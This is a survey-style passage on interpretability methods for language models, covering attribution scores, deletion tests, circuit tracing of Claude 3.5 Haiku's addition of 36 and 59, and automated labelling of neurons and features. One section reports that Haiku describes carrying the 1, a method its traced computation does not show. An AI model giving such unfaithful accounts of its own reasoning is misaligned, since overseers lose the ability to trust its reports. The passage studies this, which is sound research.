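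A case counted as a failure if the model copied its answer from the passage but the answer word was not among the top five highlights. In a sample of these failures, about a third of those on short passages had highlights on punctuation or words such as "The". On longer passages, the highlights were often on names and descriptions near the answer. In two of the datasets, about half of the failures had highlights on parts of the question.

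With the same models and data, integrated gradients and attention weights had scored well on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the deletion tests most researchers use. One possible reason is that they highlighted words in the question. Deleting part of the question will damage almost any answer, so a method that highlights it can pass a deletion test while revealing nothing about the source. Sun and colleagues nevertheless see a possible link between deletion tests and checks against known sources, because ablation tends to do well on both. Their results support a weaker claim, that a good deletion score does not guarantee a useful explanation.

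The five models were GPT2-XL, two Pythia models and two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. All are small and old by 2026 standards. Larger models may use many heads to read a passage, which would make a method that displays a single head less informative. The benchmark also covers only short answers from one source, not answers that combine several passages or combine a passage with information from the model's training.

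### Why a score can fail to predict behaviour

Some problems with attribution scores are mathematical, so a better model or a finer calculation would not fix them. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a class of methods can do no better than guessing when people use the scores to predict how a model responds to changes. The class includes integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values.

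Suppose a loan model considers only income. It gives an applicant who earns £31,000 a 0.5 probability of approval. The baseline is an income of zero, where the probability is 0.1. By completeness, income must get a score of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The applicant wants to know whether earning more would help.

In one possible model, the probability rises steadily with income. In another, it rises to 0.8 at £20,000, then falls to 0.5 at £31,000 and keeps falling. Both models give income a score of 0.4, so someone who sees only the score can't tell whether earning more helps or hurts.

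The general proof has the same structure:

1. Choose any two behaviours near the input that the user wants to distinguish, such as "rising" and "falling".
2. Build a model with the first behaviour near the input. Further away, where the baseline lies, bend its output until the feature gets a chosen score. This leaves the behaviour near the input unchanged.
3. Build a model with the second behaviour and bend it in the same way until the feature gets the same score.
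4. Any rule that looks only at the score must give the same verdict on both models, so it is wrong about at least one of them. A rule that adds randomness does no better than a coin toss.

The proof requires three conditions. First, the method must be complete and linear. Linear here means that when the model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Second, the feature must be able to take many values, including some baseline values outside the neighbourhood the user asks about. Third, the range of possible models must be wide enough to include the bent ones, as it is for ordinary neural networks. If the user knows the model is a simple linear formula, the bent versions are impossible and the scores become informative again.

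The theorem concerns the worst case, so the researchers also ran experiments. They trained small networks on five tabular and three image datasets, then tried to infer from the scores whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME, which describe the model near the input, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

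None of these networks was a language model, and the theorem applies only loosely to text. The proof needs inputs with more than two values, but a word is either present or absent. Embeddings can vary continuously, but a slight change to an embedding usually doesn't correspond to any edit a person could make. For language models, the theorem is therefore mainly a reason not to assume that changing a high-scoring word would change the answer.

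Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define exactly what they want to know and then query the model directly. One of their examples tests whether a model responds to ten pixels that contain a watermark. If the model's output cannot change faster than its input, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a sensitive model more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this approach cannot cover every question about a long prompt. But many practical questions involve only a few features. To find out whether "Northfield" affects a loan decision, an auditor can replace it with other place names and run the model again. Sun and colleagues' benchmark relies on the same kind of query. One run without the passage shows whether the model would still have answered "Newport", which is better evidence of the answer's source than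 any of the four sets of highlights.

### Deletion tests in 2026

Most new highlighting methods still rely on deletion tests for evidence, and work published in 2026 found further faults in these tests. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, kept the highlighted fifth of the words in each text and either deleted the rest or replaced them with words from other texts. They compared the two approaches by counting how often the highlighted words preserved the model's prediction better than an equal number of random words.

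For a Llama 3.2 model judging whether one sentence follows from another, words chosen by attention weights beat random words 86.4% of the time when the words were deleted, but only 42.6% when they were replaced. Gradients scored about 83% or 84% on both tests, so which method looked better depended on the test. Large gaps between the tests were the exception. For a Qwen model on the same task, the two results were nearly identical, at about 77%. Of 56 combinations of model, task and method, 18 did worse than random words under deletion. Most of these used gradients, which often gave the highest scores to words such as "a" at the start of a sentence.

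Replacement avoids unnatural gaps in the text, but words drawn from other texts can be just as out of place. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* describes a more careful version, which considers every token that could stand in a given position and weights each by how well it fits the surrounding text, according to the model itself. The score is

log [ p(response | prompt) / average of p(response | prompt with the token replaced) ].

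A negative score for part of a prompt means the response would have been more likely with a typical replacement. In one example, a small Llama model gave a confused answer about a space probe. The prompt introduced the text with the word "Passage", and the second half of that word had a negative score. The model's top replacement turned the word into something close to "Sentence", and changing the prompt accordingly produced a clearer answer. The experiments covered only seven prompts and eight models with fewer than two billion parameters, so they are more an illustration of the method than a test of it.

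A different fault affects soft deletion tests, in which a word with a score of 0.9 has a 90% chance of staying. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that a method can do well on these tests by giving high scores to many words, because more of the text then stays in place. On film reviews, random scores kept an average of 80 words, while integrated gradients kept 18. The random scores also had the higher sufficiency, 0.132 compared with 0.089, where higher is better.

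Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the words. Random scores then came last on sufficiency, as they should, but on comprehensiveness they still tied with integrated gradients for one of the two models tested. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention, had the best average comprehensiveness for both models. No method was consistently best on sufficiency. Because Huang and Chan designed both the corrected test and Grad-ELLM, an independent comparison would be more convincing.

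The largest recent gains come from layer-wise target propagation, which Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, introduced. It runs the model once and stores the activations. Then it takes the list of numbers that the last matrix uses to score the answer token and passes it backwards through the network, replacing each non-linear step with a linear approximation. At the input, it multiplies the result by each token's embedding to get that token's score. Jantsch and colleagues measured how much of the answer's probability survived when they kept only the top tokens, and subtracted how much survived when they blanked those tokens. With Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

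| Method | Factual statements | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Average attention weights | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

The new method's lead is largest on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words, and small on questions about a passage. Integrated gradients and attention weights also do well on those questions, but Sun and colleagues found that neither gave much indication of whether a model had used its passage. Although the two studies used different models, this finding is a reason not to treat 74.8 as proof that the new method would identify the source. Jantsch and colleagues did not test it on prompts with known sources.

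They also made one check that does not depend on blanking tokens. Layer-wise target propagation can score attention heads too, so they compared its scores for 1,024 heads with the results of activation patching, which measures each head's effect by intervening on it. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.80 and shared 14 of their top 20 heads. On questions about a passage, layer-wise target propagation took 129 seconds and activation patching took about 5,400. The agreement between the two methods is better evidence than another deletion score, but it covers attention heads on a single task, not the words a user would see highlighted.

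## Following one sum through the network: how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Highlighting shows at best which words in a prompt mattered, not what the network did with them. For "36+59=", even a perfect highlighting method would only mark the two numbers. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a way to trace some of the steps between the prompt and the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that led to one output on one prompt. One of the cases studied is the sum 36 + 59, which Haiku gets right, though it then gives a wrong explanation of how it found the answer.

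### Replacing neurons with features

The feed-forward part of each layer consists of neurons, simple units that each output one number. A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a diagram of neurons would be hard to read. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for the feed-forward parts, called a cross-layer transcoder, whose units are features. A feature is a direction in activation space that researchers take to stand for one concept, such as Texas or "a number ending in 6".

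At each layer ℓ, the substitute multiplies the activation by a matrix and keeps only the results that exceed a threshold. This gives a list a(ℓ), mostly zeros, of how active each of that layer's features is. To imitate the output of the feed-forward part, the substitute adds up the contributions of the active features at this layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ),

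where each D is a matrix of learned weights. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ(ℓ) and the original output, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. The researchers labelled features mainly by reading texts that activate them.

The substitute imitates the original model imperfectly. For Haiku, the reconstruction error was 21.7%. For a smaller, 18-layer research model, the substitute matched the original's most likely next token on only half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest predictions.

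To study a single prompt, the researchers add an error term to the substitute at each layer and position, equal to whatever it got wrong there. They also copy the attention weights and the factors that rescale activations between layers from Haiku's own run, and hold both fixed. This "local replacement model" gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt, although it may compute it through different steps.

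### From features to a graph

With attention fixed, active features affect later features in simple proportion. The influence of a source s on a target t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is how active the source is and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. The target's total input is the sum of these influences. Suppose a feature for "the sum ends in 5" receives 3.0 from a feature for "6 plus 9", 0.4 from an error term and −0.2 from another feature. Its input is 3.2, and it becomes active if this exceeds its threshold.

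The graph has a node for each prompt token, active feature, error term and likely output token. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph. They add up each node's influence on the output along every path, much as CAGE does for sentences. They keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one connection in 500. Then they manually group features with similar roles.

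The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers suppress or swap a group of features in the original model and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

### Two paths to 95

Arithmetic is regular enough for the researchers to check what each feature responds to on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, the graph contains two main paths, which run in parallel:

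| Step | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number | "Add something near 57" | "Add something ending in 9" |
| Combining the two | "Something near 36 plus something near 60" | "Ends in 6 plus ends in 9" |
| Describing the sum | "Near 92" | "Ends in 5" |

If "near 92" covers the numbers from 88 to 97, 95 is the only one that ends in 5. The rough estimate determines the tens digit, so this strategy needs no separate step for carrying. The full graph also includes another path of intermediate precision and a late feature for sums ending in 95.

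Lindsey and colleagues call the features in the middle row lookup-table features, because they work like entries in a memorised addition table. The network needs some such step for a mathematical reason. A feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, say f(x) + g(y). Suppose one feature were active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, as a general "sum is 5" feature would have to be. Since

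[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)],

at least one of the sums on the right must also exceed the threshold. The feature would then be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which is 5. The network must therefore combine particular pairs first and merge the results afterwards.

When the researchers suppressed the features for a final 6, the last-digit path shut down, the rough-size path stayed mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98. The 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as though the 9 in 59 had been counted twice. But suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, when 6 + 6 would suggest 92, so Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. Both answers stayed in the nineties, as expected if a separate path supplies the size. Suppressing the rough-size features disrupted the estimate but left the last-digit path intact.

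These tests are weaker than they may look. Lindsey and colleagues "suppress" a feature by setting it to the negative of its normal value, a state that ordinary text would not produce. They also usually pick the range of layers where the intervention has the largest effect. The intervention method guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features, so they rely mostly on changes in the model's output.

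The "6 plus 9" feature was also active in texts that contain no explicit sum. In one, a citation gives volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and Haiku has to predict the year. The answer is 1995, which is 36 added to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does addition rather than merely recognising the format of a sum. It also extends a finding about one prompt some way towards a global explanation.

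### "Carried the 1"

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku in a conversation for a one-word answer to 36 + 59, then asked how it got 95. Haiku described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The graph for the "95" in this conversation contained the same set of addition features as before.

The reply is partly right, since the network does combine a final 6 with a final 9. But the graph shows no carrying or separate sum of the tens digits, and the reply omits the rough estimate. The reply also describes a sequence of steps, while the graph shows parallel paths. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) suggests that models may often give sequential explanations that hide parallel computation, though it calls its comparison with the human brain speculative.

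The graph is incomplete, so the model may compute a carry that the substitute failed to capture, and later studies of other models make the question harder. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers. The model's activations seemed to hold a continuous "carry potential" for each column, which is the digit sum of the next column to the right divided by 10, plus the digit sum of the column after that divided by 100, and so on. For the tens column of 36 + 59, the potential is 15/10 = 1.5, and its whole part is the 1 that a pupil would carry. Adding the potential to the tens digits gives 3 + 5 + 1.5 = 9.5, a tenth of the answer. A continuous carry is therefore close to an estimate of the sum's size, and finding one would not by itself show that a model uses the school method.

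Finding that a carry can be read from the activations also does little to show that the model uses it. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, trained simple classifiers that recovered carries from the activations of Olmo-3-7B. Dalton then tried to switch the carry on or off in 64 pairs of sums. One method produced the predicted answer 12.5% of the time in the fully trained model, and direct activation patching never did. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, describes an apparent carry signal that was probably the tens digit of the answer. However, *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found largely separate circuits for each digit position and concluded that other mechanisms probably handle carries. No one has yet shown or ruled out that a language model carries the one internally as a pupil would.

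On the available evidence, Haiku's reply is an unfaithful self-explanation. This case shows that a model can give a correct answer and describe a valid method that isn't the one it used, but not how often this happens. The question was also ambiguous, because "how did you get that?" can be a request to show that 95 is right, and the reply does that correctly.

Haiku described carrying after it had answered, so the description could not have contributed to the 95. But when Olmo writes out its working before answering, the written carries have an effect. Dalton blocked the fully trained model's attention to statements about carries, and this changed its later predictions more than blocking random statements did.

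### Could it have answered otherwise?

Anthropic suggests that Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to calculate them internally without such guidance, and this account doesn't link the two skills. Human text often explains addition by carrying the one and never describes Haiku's features, so the school method is the obvious explanation for Haiku to give, however it computes the sum.

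Haiku could still have described its method more accurately, since people do write about estimating a total and then working out its last digit. But a model that repeated this strategy from a textbook would be right by luck. A faithful reply would have to depend on the calculation, so that suppressing the rough-size path, for example, changed what the model said about its method.

More recent experiments suggest that such a dependence is possible for some internal states. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) identifies a small set of activation patterns, each linked to a word, that Claude can report when asked. The researchers asked Claude to silently think of a sport, then replaced its pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", and Claude named rugby. When they asked it to silently work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, the patterns for "nine" and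 then "seven" appeared. These patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and Claude is less able to report the rest.

A model might therefore be able to report an intermediate value, such as a rough total of 92, if it holds that value in a form it can report. Describing the procedure requires more, because the network could pass on the results of its two paths without representing anywhere that it used two paths.

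People have a similar difficulty. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes experiments by Johansson and colleagues, who asked participants to choose the more attractive of two faces and then secretly gave them the other one. Many participants did not notice and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. The mechanisms differ between people and models, but in both cases a fluent explanation is poor evidence of access to the process that produced the answer or choice.

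### What the graphs miss, and what later work has changed

Addition is a favourable case. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes. Even for addition, they sometimes mislabelled features when they had only text examples. They mistook a "6 plus 9" feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature and corrected this by checking every possible sum, which can't be done for features about, say, harmful requests.

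Error terms can also block the trace. They feed into other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so a path that reaches one stops there. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled letters, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so they could not find where the refusal began.

Fixing the attention weights causes a different gap, because the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why. When Haiku is asked in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it answers "B". The graph attributes this to a feature for text that follows "(b)" but does not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. A follow-up on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for this research, adds attributions for attention, which the researchers used to confirm some explanations they previously could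 not check. The research group OpenMOSS has replaced attention with more readable units. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, now produces such graphs for the small model Qwen3-1.7B.

Reading a graph is still slow. A trained researcher can often spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours, but confirming it takes longer. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) offers a way to group features automatically. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends the method to models that process images, still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

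Other groups have rebuilt the method on open models. Researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, say in a joint report introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath that these replications reproduced many of the original findings. By the time of that report, users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. The library *CLT-Forge* (2026) helps outsiders train the substitutes. Work on open models matters because nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the original experiment on Haiku, whose weights are not public.

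The joint report also questions the lookup tables. Kantamneni and Tegmark had found that other models represent numbers on a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. For example, if one turn of a circle stands for ten units, each unit is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. They add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180, the position of 5. A transcoder may "shatter" this smooth structure into many separate features, one for each combination of digits, in which case the lookup table would be partly a product of the transcoder. The broader picture still holds, because the helix account also has separate components for a number's size and its last digit.

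The number of steps in a graph is also uncertain. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy model whose true circuit is known, and shows that a cross-layer transcoder can turn a long chain of steps into several short ones that give the same output. The penalty on active features can encourage this, because a shorter chain needs fewer of them. The evidence from real language models is preliminary, but the same risk applies to Haiku's graph. The interventions on Haiku are stronger evidence for separate size and last-digit paths than for the exact sequence of features along each path.

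## Labelling every neuron: GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL

The features in an attribution graph need labels before anyone can read it. A label such as "active on days of the week" is a global explanation of one part of a network. Large networks have far too many parts to label by hand. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Most automated labelling since has followed the same basic design.

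### Explaining, simulating and scoring

The method repeats three steps for every neuron.

1. GPT-4 reads texts that strongly activate the neuron and writes a short label for what they have in common.
2. GPT-4 receives the label and some test texts, without the neuron's real activations, and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token. This is the simulation.
3. Ordinary code compares the predictions with the real activations and calculates their correlation, which is the label's score.

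With a for the real activations, s for the simulated ones, and a bar for an average over all the tokens, the score is

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²].

Suppose the label is "days of the week" and the text is "We meet on Thursday". GPT-4 predicts 0, 0, 0 and 10, and the real activations are 0, 0, 0 and 8. The score is a perfect 1, because correlation ignores scale. A label unrelated to the neuron would score about 0.

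Most labels scored poorly. About 1,700 neurons (0.6%) had labels that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI described most of these neurons as not very interesting. Scores improved when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its labels after seeing the neurons' activations on them. Scores fell sharply when GPT-4 labelled larger networks.

Explanations scored poorly partly because individual neurons were hard to label. According to Bau Lab's course notes *Automated Interpretability*, neurons in layer 10 had an average score of 0.147. When the researchers searched the same layer for directions in activation space that were easier to label, the average rose to 0.718.

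### How a wrong label can get a perfect score

A few months later, Huang, Geiger and colleagues audited the best of these labels in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They began with a weakness in the scoring, which tested each label on only ten texts, five containing the neuron's strongest activations and five picked at random.

Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but GPT-4 labels it "the years 2000 and 2001". The five top texts all contain "2000", so the label does well on them. The mistake comes to light only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If a share p of all texts contain it, the chance of this is

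1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p.

If one text in 1,000 mentions 2001, a simulator that applies the label exactly would get a perfect score about 99.5% of the time, even though half of the label is wrong.

The same weakness affects any label that is too broad. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open labelling tools, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" covers every activation but also many texts where the feature is inactive. The narrower label "'stop' after 'don't'" covers only texts where the feature is active, but it misses the cases with "won't". EleutherAI notes that simulation scores are biased towards broad labels.

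### Auditing 300 of the best labels

Huang and colleagues therefore measured the two kinds of error separately. They randomly sampled 300 neurons with scores of at least 0.8. For each label, they asked GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that the label covers, put these into sentences, and checked whether the neuron activated. They also searched a large body of text for tokens that activate the neuron, and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covers them. When they checked the resulting sentences by hand, more than 95% were valid.

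On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the examples its label covered (a precision of 0.64), and the label covered half of the neuron's activations (a recall of 0.50). F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged 0.56. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

The labels carried some information, because pairing them with random neurons gave an F1 of zero. But among these 300 neurons, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so a higher score did not indicate a more accurate label. The score may still be informative over its full range, since the sample excluded every label scoring below 0.8. The audit was also stricter than the original test, because it counted any activation above zero, while OpenAI had claimed only that labels scoring 0.8 account for most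 of a neuron's strongest activations.

Some labels are too vague to test properly. More than 30% of all labels contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks, and whether "pizza and related food items" means Italian food, pizza ingredients or both. They suggest that a formal notation such as a programming language might work better than English.

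### Swapping a neuron's value between prompts

A neuron may be active on years without helping the network use them. Huang and colleagues tested for this with prompts of the form "The year after Y is", which the model completes correctly. They applied activation patching to neurons, copying a neuron's value from a run on "The year after 2000 is" into a run on "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron carries the year, the output should change from 2024 to 2001.

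They ran tests of this kind on labels about numbers, verbs, times and places, which together cover 80,000 neurons. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, putting verbs in the past tense and naming capital cities. For each task, they ranked neurons by the score of GPT-4's label for the concept, swapped the values of the top few per cent, and compared the result with swapping the same number of random neurons.

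On most tasks, using GPT-4's labels to decide which neurons to edit worked no better than choosing at random. The labels did somewhat better for numbers, but still far worse than simply picking neurons whose activations track the relevant words. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by that measure accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping them all.

Huang and colleagues found no task where swapping a single neuron changed the output. This suggests that the network spreads such concepts over hundreds of neurons, so a neuron can fail the test even if its label is accurate. OpenAI had also warned that its labels describe only what activates a neuron, not what the neuron does next. A neuron that is active on full stops might prepare the network for a capital letter or help it count sentences. The intervention test is therefore evidence against using the labels to predict or change behaviour,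 as many people would want to.

### From neurons to features

Researchers have since largely moved from neurons to features, which they usually find with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that turns an activation x into a much longer list f, consisting mostly of zeros, and then rebuilds x from it:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂f + b₂.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣ|f|, which is an error plus a penalty on active features. Each number in f shows how active one feature is, and the matching column of W₂ is that feature's direction. The cross-layer transcoders behind Haiku's attribution graphs have a similar training goal, but they reproduce the output of the feed-forward parts instead of their own input.

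Sparse autoencoders are now common, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies of them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that sparse autoencoder features are much easier to label than neurons. It also introduced two tests that need less computation because a language model answers yes-or-no questions instead of predicting every activation. In detection, the model reads a label and a text and judges whether the text would activate the feature. In fuzzing, the model reads a label and a text with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens are the ones the label describes.

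All of these scores depend on how the test items are built. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) tested whether simple rules that ignore the label could get high scores. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five top texts first. A rule that predicts 1 for every token in those texts and 0 for every other token scored 0.227 on average across 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, while GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160. GPT-4 did not see the order of the files, so it was not using this shortcut. But knowing which texts activate a neuron is enough to get a modest score, even without knowing which words in them do.

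The fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia are also flawed because the software marks more tokens in the wrong examples than in the right ones. A rule that only counts the marks, and is given the number in the wrong examples, reached 96.9% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the labels.

Chen does not conclude that published rankings of labels are wrong. Removing the flaw hardly changed the accuracy of the one original scoring model available for the test, so that model had probably not relied on the flaw. Labels also carry information, since another model, Jev, scored 0.197 on the GPT-2 XL neurons with the correct labels and 0.017 when Chen shuffled them.

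### Testing labels on newly written text

As the "2001" example shows, a label that is too broad can pass a test on existing text. Someone who suspects the mistake can write a sentence containing "2001" and check the activation. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) automates this. GPT-5 proposes four labels for a feature, writes a sentence that should activate it if a label is right, and checks how active the feature was. It then accepts the label, rejects it, revises it or tries another sentence.

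Neuronpedia labelled one feature of the model Qwen3-4b "English negative contractions using 'n't'". SAGE tried "won't" and "don't", found that neither had an effect, and narrowed the label to "can't".

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method on ten features from each of four layers in three models. Their main measure, generative accuracy, is how reliably new text written from the label activates the feature. At the deepest layer tested in GPT-OSS-20b, SAGE scored 0.67 and Neuronpedia's method scored 0.12. SAGE's advantage was smaller when the labels were used to predict activations on existing text. The scores at the same layer were 0.68 and 0.52, and SAGE showed no gain at one layer of Qwen3-4b.

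*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the same idea for training. Its model receives a feature's direction and proposes several labels. A second model writes texts from each label, and the label whose texts activate the feature most strongly serves as the good example in the next round of training. In one case, Neuronpedia's label described web development in general, and a text written from it did not activate the feature. The SAEExplainer model labelled the feature as the programming language Dart, and a text written from that label activated it strongly.

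Across six layers of three models, their labels had a generative accuracy of 27% to 58%. They scored higher than labels by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on every layer, but still failed often.

Generative accuracy has the opposite bias to simulation. Every text written from the label "'stop' after 'don't'" would activate EleutherAI's example feature, so the label would score perfectly despite missing "won't". A good label therefore needs to pass both kinds of test. Generative accuracy also favours SAGE and SAEExplainer, because both improve labels by writing text that should activate the feature.

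### When the scores disagree

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) collected labels from three language models for each of 16,384 features of Gemma-2-9B, and scored every label on three measures, including detection and fuzzing. A label that scores well on detection but badly on fuzzing may describe the right kind of text but the wrong words in it.

Three experts then used a visual tool to inspect features and sort them into categories. They estimated that 45% to 51% of the features had good labels. Most of the others were active on texts in which the experts could find no common pattern, so no label would have described them well. A rule based only on the automatic scores wrongly classed 58% of these patternless features as well explained.

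The overall percentages are rough because each expert gave a final category to only about 100 features by hand, and a classifier extended these judgements to the rest. The experts' judgements were much more accurate than the classifier's when checked against a reference set that one of the researchers made with help from a language model.

Even accurate labels can mislead when read one at a time. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. Someone who monitored only the first feature would miss "state" and could not tell this from the feature's label.

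Labels describe what activates a feature, while attribution scores can estimate how much the feature contributes to an output. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested such scores for 116 features from the small model GPT-2, using film reviews. They increased each feature's activation, measured how the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed, and compared the change with the feature's score.

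The best attribution methods had correlations of only 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effect, and they could not predict its direction. The methods correlated much more strongly with one another, at 0.42 to 0.80, so agreement between them is poor evidence that any of them is right. The test may understate their accuracy, because the attribution scores explained a separate classifier trained on the features, while the interventions measured changes in GPT-2 itself. The classifier and GPT-2 may use the features differently.

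### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanation methods for neural networks have a similar problem, because many produce plausible findings even when the network's weights are random. Such a network has learned no strategy for these methods to find.

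In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, automated labels for the resulting features scored about as well as those for trained models. An untrained network still gives different words different activations, so a feature may respond to one particular word, and a label naming that word would be correct. A high score therefore shows that the label fits the feature, but not that the network learned the feature or uses it.

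Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the trained language model intact and restricted the autoencoder instead. They held the features' directions at or near random values, or fixed the patterns that activate them at random values. Labels for these features scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. They also tried four autoencoder designs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. All four rebuilt the data fairly well, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%.

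The remedy that the dead salmon paper proposes is to run the same method on many randomised copies of the network and see how often they do as well as the trained one. With B copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

If none of 100 copies matches the trained network, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty copies are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

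The paper tries this test on simple classifiers that read information from a network's activations. On BERT, an older language model, classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on 100 random versions of BERT. Classifiers for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, passed the test only at the middle layers. The paper does not run the test on neuron or feature labels, though the same formula would work with the average label score.

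The paper acknowledges that beating random networks is a low bar, because several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well. In its example, two internal units, A and B, both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. An explanation that mentions only A predicts every output correctly, as does one that mentions only B. But setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which the explanation based on B cannot predict. The paper recommends that researchers report all such explanations, not just the one their method produced, until they find an intervention that distinguishes between them.

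## Summarising a model's decisions as rules: the GloVE method

People who depend on a model often want to know how it behaves as a whole, for example which requests a safety filter will block. One way to find out is to collect many of the model's decisions and summarise them as rules, without examining its internals. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) does this for two language models that classify prompts as harmful or harmless, IBM's Granite Guardian and Meta's Llama Guard. In the method's first stage, CLoVE explains individual decisions. In the second, GloVE merges these local explanations into a global one, a set of rules that describes how the classifier decides.

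### Reasons for and against one decision

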